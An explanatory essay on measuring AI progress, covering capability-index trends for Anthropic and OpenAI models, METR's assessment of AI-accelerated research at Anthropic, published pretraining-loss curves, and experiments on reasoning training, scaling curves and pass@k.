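Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, level with a GPT-5 that was then three and a half months old. But the picture changes if we compare it with earlier Opus models:

| Model | Release | Score | Rate since previous Opus | Distance below trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 [140.9 to 144.5] | | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 [142.3 to 146.2] | 7 a year | 5.5 |
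| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 [148.0 to 152.7] | 18 a year | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 [153.3 to 156.6] | 25 a year | 2.2 |

The intervals for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 do not overlap, so the gain between them is unlikely to be noise. Someone who used only Opus models would have seen a small improvement in August and large ones in November and February.

The November step was less remarkable when compared with the rest of the industry. Opus 4.5 was about as far below the trend as Opus 4 had been in May, so much of its gain only reversed Opus 4.1's fall further below the trend. Opus 4.6 then halved the gap. If users' impressions followed the index, those who stayed with one company's models would have felt a bigger jump than those who switched to whichever model was best.

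### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The cause of Anthropic's rise drew much more attention in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

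METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which also includes models the company has not released. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference arose because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

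METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

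An argument by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to agree about late 2025. Cotra did not take part in METR's project. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace means that efficiency must improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
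2. Finding such improvements takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which agrees with the last figure. But the acceleration began in October 2025, before most programmers had found that agents worked, so it seems unlikely that agents were already quadrupling researchers' output.

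### A step, a steeper slope or both

Some of the rise might be a single step. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was far stronger than its predecessors, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations other than acceleration. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, might simply have caught up. Mythos might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since it cost users about five times as much as earlier models, in which case the jump would be a one-time level shift.

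Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, at Mythos. The unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress could both have occurred. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and this matched the points quite well. dprkay also expects a delay between the arrival of a better AI research assistant and its effect on the next model, because training takes time and researchers need to learn how to use the assistant. AI assistance is therefore a better explanation for mid-2026 than for the preceding winter. METR was confident that Anthropic's training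 compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out one alternative explanation.

### The case for one doubling per laboratory

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, contains a different explanation. In a comment on METR's findings, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 reflected OpenAI's. OpenAI introduced reasoning training, pulled ahead and stayed there, so for a time its trend and the industry's were the same. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025.

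Each company's pace has doubled once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's doubling came from large-scale reasoning training, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of that, the leading edge of the industry should now be moving at about four times its original pace, which it is not.

We can check this roughly against Epoch AI's table by taking each company's best scores at the start and end of two periods:

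| Developer | First period | Points a year | Second period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to August 2024) | 2.0 | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro (September 2024 to April 2026) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 22.4 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L to Gemini 2.0 Flash (May 2023 to February 2025) | 12.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash (March 2025 to August 2026) | 9.1 |

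The dates fit nostalgebraist's account better than the sizes of the changes do. OpenAI's pace rose far more than twofold, although the interval for GPT-4 is nine points wide and a different starting model would change the result considerably. Anthropic's second figure depends heavily on Fable 5. Ending the period twelve days earlier, with Opus 4.8, lowers the rate to 16.4 points a year. Google gained almost nine points in eight weeks when it moved to Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not improve faster afterwards, so reasoning training there looks like a one-time gain.

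Anthropic's earlier scores also complicate nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of only 8.6 points a year. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic did a second, much larger round of reasoning training shortly before October 2025. This is plausible because OpenAI also expanded its reasoning training over several models, but public information does not confirm it.

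### Evidence that could settle the cause

Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Computation spent on reasoning training, model by model.** A steep increase at Anthropic just before October 2025 would favour nostalgebraist. METR had access to Anthropic's metrics on reinforcement learning, but outsiders do not.
- **OpenAI's pace since late 2025.** OpenAI's researchers had good coding agents too, and reasoning training was no longer new there. If AI assistance was the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. Its best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro and by 18.2 from there to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol, in July, did not beat that score. This is at most a weak sign of a second acceleration, and the data stop before GPT-6.
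- **Progress that reasoning training cannot produce directly.** AI assistants should help with every part of research, including pretraining and tasks like those in WeirdML. OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 is evidence of this kind.
- **The slope in 2027.** A single change in training method should leave a new, constant pace. AI assistance should keep increasing the pace as the assistants improve, unless good ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

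On the jump of late 2025, the two sides disagree mainly about why the faster pace continued. They are closer on what started it, since METR suspected other causes at the start of the acceleration, and reasoning training is an obvious candidate.

### Whether the points are equal

All these rates depend on the assumption that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, just as a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. No measure of AI capability is known to have this property, and without it, whether progress counts as "steady" or "accelerating" depends on the scale used.

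The logistic formula determines the spacing between models on the index. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. This formula is a convention, and another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while placing the models at different distances. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores show the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them.

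Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well. By their formula, the time horizon doubles with about every 4.5 points, so a steady rise in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon in hours. Experiments can't show whether progress is better described as steady or exponential until people agree on what they want to measure.

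The choice of benchmarks can also affect the shape of the trend. dprkay suggests that the index may tend towards straight lines because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to benchmarks. But if the tests that became popular in 2024 rewarded long reasoning, both the index and METR's time horizons could show an acceleration that year because of the choice of tests, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim goes further than METR's index figures, which show only that points were accumulating twice as fast.

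Some comparisons avoid the problem because they use only order and dates. We can ask how long after OpenAI each company reached the same score. The answer would be the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order:

| Score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 143 | o1, 17 December 2024 | Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 156 days |
| About 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 166 days |
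| About 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 109 days |
| About 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| About 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

Anthropic's delay fell by 110 days between September 2025 and February 2026 and changed little before or after. An error of two points in one model's score would shift a delay by about seven weeks, so the pattern is only suggestive. It points to a burst of progress at Anthropic in the same months as the programmers' reports. It also looks more like Anthropic was catching up with its main rival, as Todd had suggested, than like it had begun to improve permanently faster.

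## Training records published by the laboratories

Index scores reflect every stage of training, so they cannot show whether faster progress came from pretraining or later stages. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed with its curve on 4 December. Developers rarely share such figures because they show competitors where a company stands, but Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were more urgent than keeping them private. He wants developers to agree on levels of loss that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better.

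### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested all its models on the same sample of its own source code, which it had kept out of their training data. The team that built GPT-4.5 already relied on loss on internal code rather than public benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. The measure therefore predates 2026 and was not invented to suit the results.

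KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values Pachocki gives in his text and the abilities he associates with each. The perplexities in the third column follow from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
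| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

These differences matter more than their size suggests because they are averages over every token. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 40% to 47%.

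The models of 2024 and 2025 hardly appear in this list because their losses changed little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a period that includes GPT-4o. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 more than a year later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

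### Rising ability at nearly constant loss

OpenAI's models became far more capable during the flat stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a sixtyfold increase. Comparing the loss with OpenAI's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also shows how loosely the two were connected:

| Period | OpenAI's loss | Rise in OpenAI's best index score |
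|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to August 2024 | Little change | 2.0 points a year |
| September 2024 to December 2025 | Little change, apart from GPT-4.5 | 14.8 points a year |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Starts to fall quickly | 18.2 points a year |

The second period starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models. From the first period to the second, the loss stayed roughly level while the index began to rise about seven times as fast.

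In Lorica's figures, GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's pace in the second period, and a better base model cannot explain much of it. Epoch AI's own table puts o3 at about 147, so the exact gap depends on the version of the index.

GPT-4.5 also shows that loss alone does not determine how well a model can program. OpenAI released it without reasoning training in February 2025, ten months before GPT-5.2. It had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's customers did not see a breakthrough in programming until GPT-5.2.

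OpenAI's gains up to December 2025 therefore came mostly from work done after pretraining. Pretraining research may still have continued while the loss stayed constant, because a developer that finds a more efficient recipe can use it either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. The second choice would not show on OpenAI's chart, but it makes reasoning training cheaper, because the model writes a huge number of attempted solutions during that stage. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would reveal such gains.

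### The steeper fall after February 2026

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

GPT-3.5 strongly affects the first slope. A decline of 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 totals between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on when in 2022 the line begins. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so the line is consistent with almost no progress after GPT-4.

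The usual scaling law would not lead anyone to expect the second slope. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. In symbols, if compute grows by a factor *k* a year:

yearly fall in loss ≈ exponent × ln k × (loss − floor)

The exponent and the floor are fixed for a given recipe, and the loss is the same just before and just after the bend. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln *k* must therefore become 7.1 times as large, which means raising *k* to the power 7.1. Here *k* can include efficiency improvements as well as extra chips, since halving the compute a recipe needs has the same effect as doubling the compute available.

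The *k* needed to produce the sevenfold ratio depends on the earlier pace. If *k* had been 2, it would have to rise to about 137, and no developer can multiply its effective compute by that much every year. If OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled, with *k* at 1.3, a rise to about 6.4 would be enough. The ratio therefore reflects the slow progress of 2023 to 2025 as much as the fast progress of 2026.

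The second slope also depends on only a few models. Connected lines cannot represent a sudden drop in loss, so if OpenAI made one large improvement in early 2026, the fit would show part of it as a steeper slope. The same problem affected Epoch AI's first estimate of when the index accelerated.

### A backlog of research and computing power

Public information explains most of the bend, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong. The argument runs as follows:

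1. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements, and the company kept acquiring chips.
2. In about March 2026, close to METR's bend, OpenAI had a model with the code name Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
3. Five or six months then passed between Spud and the model that became GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to train again on a larger scale.

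gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 supports the argument because it had already reached GPT-5.5's loss in February 2025. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models down to a level the company had reached before. But GPT-6.2's loss is well below that level, and an unreleased model's is lower still.

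If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog and spare chips. The bend would then be mostly a one-time shift, and a forecaster who extended the trend of 0.156 a year would overestimate future progress.

### AI-assisted research

Another possibility is that OpenAI's researchers made faster progress because AI was helping them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released in July, reports that over six months the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold, and its agents' token use grew about 22-fold. While testing GPT-5.6, researchers generated more than twice as many tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that these numbers do not measure research progress.

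The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The six months began in January 2026, and METR's bend is in February. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled the recipe for a model that appeared in February or March before most of that growth happened. AI assistance is therefore unlikely to have started the fall in loss, though it could have helped to continue it later in the year.

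Newer figures from OpenAI give another reason for caution. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) reports that researchers' token use has risen by about 900% since July and that lines of code per contributor have also risen steeply, but that the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. A tenfold increase in tokens has come with surprisingly few extra experiments, which matters if progress in pretraining depends on trying many ideas. Researchers may instead be running better or larger experiments, and a shortage of chips could limit how many they can run, however quickly agents write the code.

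### Better data and better recipes

Efficiency can also improve without a backlog or help from AI. Magic, a small company that cannot afford 100,000 chips, gives a recent example in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation, for about $0.5 million. A run ten times as large, for about $4 million, gave lower perplexity than any openly available base model. Comparable gains at OpenAI would be more than enough to bend its curve.

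Such gains can come from the design of the model or from its training data. A fuller version of the scaling law separates the two quantities that a developer increases when it adds compute:

loss = floor + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. Cleaner or more relevant data lowers the last term, just as a larger *D* does.

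Two of the best-known improvements in design and method are too old to explain progress in 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* identifies them as the move to the transformer in 2017 and 2018, which made a huge difference, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data. In a 2026 experiment, Patel and Han attributed more of the gain in pretraining efficiency to data than to model design.

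If data also made the difference at OpenAI, the loss curve is harder to interpret. OpenAI measures loss on code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers adjust. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Lourie and colleagues' finding that equal loss implies equal ability held only for models trained on the same data, and OpenAI's data has surely changed since 2022.

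### Tokenizers and other measurement problems

A change in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, and GPT-4o introduced one with a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this.

Suppose the test code contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss is 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96 per token. That model would look worse than GPT-4, and one that had improved by 0.05 per token would appear to have made no progress.

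If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, its models improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart suggests. This would weaken the case that pretraining contributed little up to December 2025, but it would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which both came after the switch. A switch in 2024 also could not produce a bend in 2026, which would require a second switch, to shorter tokens that are easier to predict.

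Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. In a small sample, a few files that resemble a newer model's training data can lower the average noticeably. Testing the same models on several other kinds of text would show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI's code.

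### Anthropic's curve

Claude Opus 4.5 is Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's record cannot explain it. The chart Kaplan published shows that the loss of Anthropic's models also fell over time. Because the two companies measure loss on different data, only the shape and timing of their curves are comparable.

A falling loss could have contributed to every new Claude model, including Opus 4.5. To credit pretraining with the jump that programmers noticed, we would need to know that Opus 4.5's base model improved more than usual, and how much of its programming skill came from that improvement. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which is where Claude learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Even if loss dropped sharply in November 2025, we would not know how much that drop improved the model's programming. We therefore cannot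 tell from the loss curve why Opus 4.5 was better, and a second round of reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, remains a possible cause.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks to limiting AI development based on loss. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record up to December 2025 shows how much ability can rise while loss barely changes.

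### What a given loss predicts

Among models that developers train in similar ways, loss is a good guide to ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (April 2024) compared models by how many bits they need to encode each character of a text, a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Average benchmark scores had a nearly linear relationship with this measure, but the paper predates the first reasoning models. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that lower perplexity does not automatically mean a better model, according to KIberblick.

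Pachocki expects more abilities that transform the field to emerge when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the rate since February 2026, but more than three years at the earlier rate. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on whether the faster rate continues.

The forecast of what will happen is weaker still, because Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in that range and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. His list for earlier models has the same limitation. As Yudkowsky objected, people matched the abilities to the losses only after seeing both. Nobody had predicted that models would start to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76.

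The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, which adds to the difficulty. If it is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.7, the same drop removed 71%, and the next few hundredths could matter much more than the last few. Forecasters cannot tell which value is closer to the truth until the loss curve begins to flatten.

Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's loss would have been little help in predicting the jump of late 2025. GPT-5.2, the December model that Cursor singled out for long autonomous work, had about the same loss as a March 2023 model that kept repeating failed actions.

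## Experiments on reasoning training, inference compute and elicitation

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so its models must have improved for other reasons. Training after pretraining may have made them better, they may have used more computation on each answer, or harnesses and users may have made better use of their existing abilities. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on open models.

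### One training loop on a coding task

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has published an unusually complete account of reasoning training for programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. For a typical task, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives a copy of a real software project and a request for a change, with a list of requirements. It cannot see the tests for the new feature.
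2. It attempts the task eight times in separate sandboxes, using a simple harness that lets it run commands.
3. A computer tests every attempt. The reward is the share of tests for the new feature that pass, or zero if the attempt breaks any existing feature.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average of the eight. Suppose two attempts earn 0, four earn 0.5 and two earn 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the best attempts score +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the rest 0.
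5. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts slightly more likely and that of low-scoring attempts slightly less likely. The model then moves on to new tasks.

Partial credit matters because the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts. If the reward were all or nothing and the model solved a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts would get the same reward in 66% of cases, and the model would learn nothing from them.

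After a single pass through the tasks, the model did better on every benchmark that Mehta and colleagues tried, including these five:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes that affect several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
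| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over several hours | 5% | 25% |

SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the last gain is a rise from one success to five. The company also has an interest in showing that its data works. But the failures help explain how a small amount of training could have a large effect. On DeepSWE, half of the original model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything, but it defined two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put the functions in the right place and passed all 137 tests.

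Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming. The median DeepSWE attempt also fell from 150 steps to 98, so the gain did not come from working longer. Programmers described this kind of improvement in late 2025, when agents that had mostly worked began to complete tasks without constant correction.

### How returns grow with computation

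A developer deciding how much reasoning training to do needs something like a scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train models) to look for one. They found that an S-shaped curve fits better than the power law that researchers use for pretraining:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

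*C* is the compute spent on reasoning training, *C_mid* is the amount at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, *C_mid* is 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1:

| GPU-hours | 125 | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 22% | 28% | 40% | 52% | 58% | 59% |

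Each column has four times the compute of the previous one. Quadrupling adds 12 percentage points in the middle of the curve but fewer than two at the last step.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. The formula also worked for a larger model when they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

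The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower ceilings and fell behind later. An outsider who doesn't know the recipe therefore can't use the formula to predict how a laboratory's next model will perform, and even the laboratory can do so only after completing a substantial part of the training.

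Predictions for programming are less reliable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of training. They then trained for another 150 steps, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves predicted maths scores well, but their predictions for coding and planning benchmarks were more erratic. A model trained only on maths kept improving along the straight line, while one also trained on code levelled off. The two curves were almost the same over the first 200 steps, so it was not possible to tell from early results which model was approaching its limit.

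The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reasoning training, as summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Epoch AI objects that he relied mainly on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods keep improving. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, but steeply diminishing returns are consistent with the upper part of the S-shaped curve.

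### The catch-up argument

Reasoning training could grow quickly at first because it began as a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reasoning training, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reasoning training compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, which were released four months apart.

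Such growth becomes expensive once reasoning training is a large share of the budget. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining constant, starts with DeepSeek's share and repeatedly multiplies reasoning training by ten:

| Reasoning training, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.04 | |
| 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
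| 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase fits easily within the developer's compute budget, but the third requires about eight times as much compute in total. After that, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year and every tenfold increase in reasoning training brings the same gain, annual progress from reasoning training would fall to about 60% of what it was when that training grew tenfold a year. Under the S-shaped curve, the slowdown would be sharper for a model close to its ceiling.

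The LessWrong commenter who expected reasoning training to produce a one-time gain thought that this training had nearly caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. If so, progress should have slowed in 2026, but METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. At that pace, one year brings as much growth as 23 months of the original trend of doubling every seven months, so the lead over that trend would grow by 11 months a year. The commenter had estimated a total gain of less than a year if the acceleration stopped soon.

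The argument may still be right about reasoning training, because other sources of progress could have hidden a slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and better recipes can raise the ceiling on what reasoning training achieves. Developers also extended the method to new kinds of work. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team responsible for the later stages of training, says the company's first reasoning models trained mainly on problems with clear answers, such as maths and coding competitions. From late 2025, OpenAI used the same tools on messier tasks from real work. A model that is near its ceiling on competition problems may still be improving quickly at maintaining a large codebase.

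The catch-up argument gives a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but it can't show when until the laboratories publish how much compute they use for reasoning training.

### Does training add new abilities or make old ones reliable?

If reasoning training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a forecaster could look for early signs of them in models that haven't had the training. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *q* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

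pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 31% | 56% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does over four times as well on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

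Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models in maths, programming and visual reasoning when the number of attempts, *k*, was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, continued training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

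A model might also reach the right number in a maths problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems that the base model solved, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. Luck is even less likely in programming, where the code must pass every test. The researchers also checked that pass@k can detect new abilities. A small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning did consistently better than its base model across the range of *k*.

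The strongest evidence for a new ability comes from puzzles that no model could have seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for its solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training.

Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed, because the model never produced one and so had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Anyone extrapolating from those steps would have predicted failure. These results show that reasoning training can itself produce sudden jumps, at least on a narrow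 type of problem.

Even this result doesn't prove that the ability was completely absent, because with no successes in 12,800 attempts, the true average success rate could have been as high as about one in 4,000. But an ability that rare would have had no practical use.

Longer training on a wider range of tasks also brings large but uneven gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 13.9% on code. These figures measure average performance, so they can't show whether the model learned anything new.

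Cheng and colleagues found that the conflicting results depend on the model, the training data and the test. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that their base model rarely solved. On competition maths problems, the same training raised single-attempt success but lowered pass@1024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a coding benchmark.

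They also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, while others may have been too rare to show up in the base model's 16 attempts.

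The difference between a new ability and a newly reliable one matters much more to forecasters than to programmers. A programmer who needs working code can't read through 256 attempts to find the good one, so a rise in single-attempt success from 10% to 45% feels like a new ability wherever it came from. If Yue and colleagues are right about programming, a forecaster could test a base model hundreds of times to see which tasks later training might make reliable. The tests wouldn't show when that would happen, because their trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. They would also miss cases like the robot puzzle, where the early score is zero.

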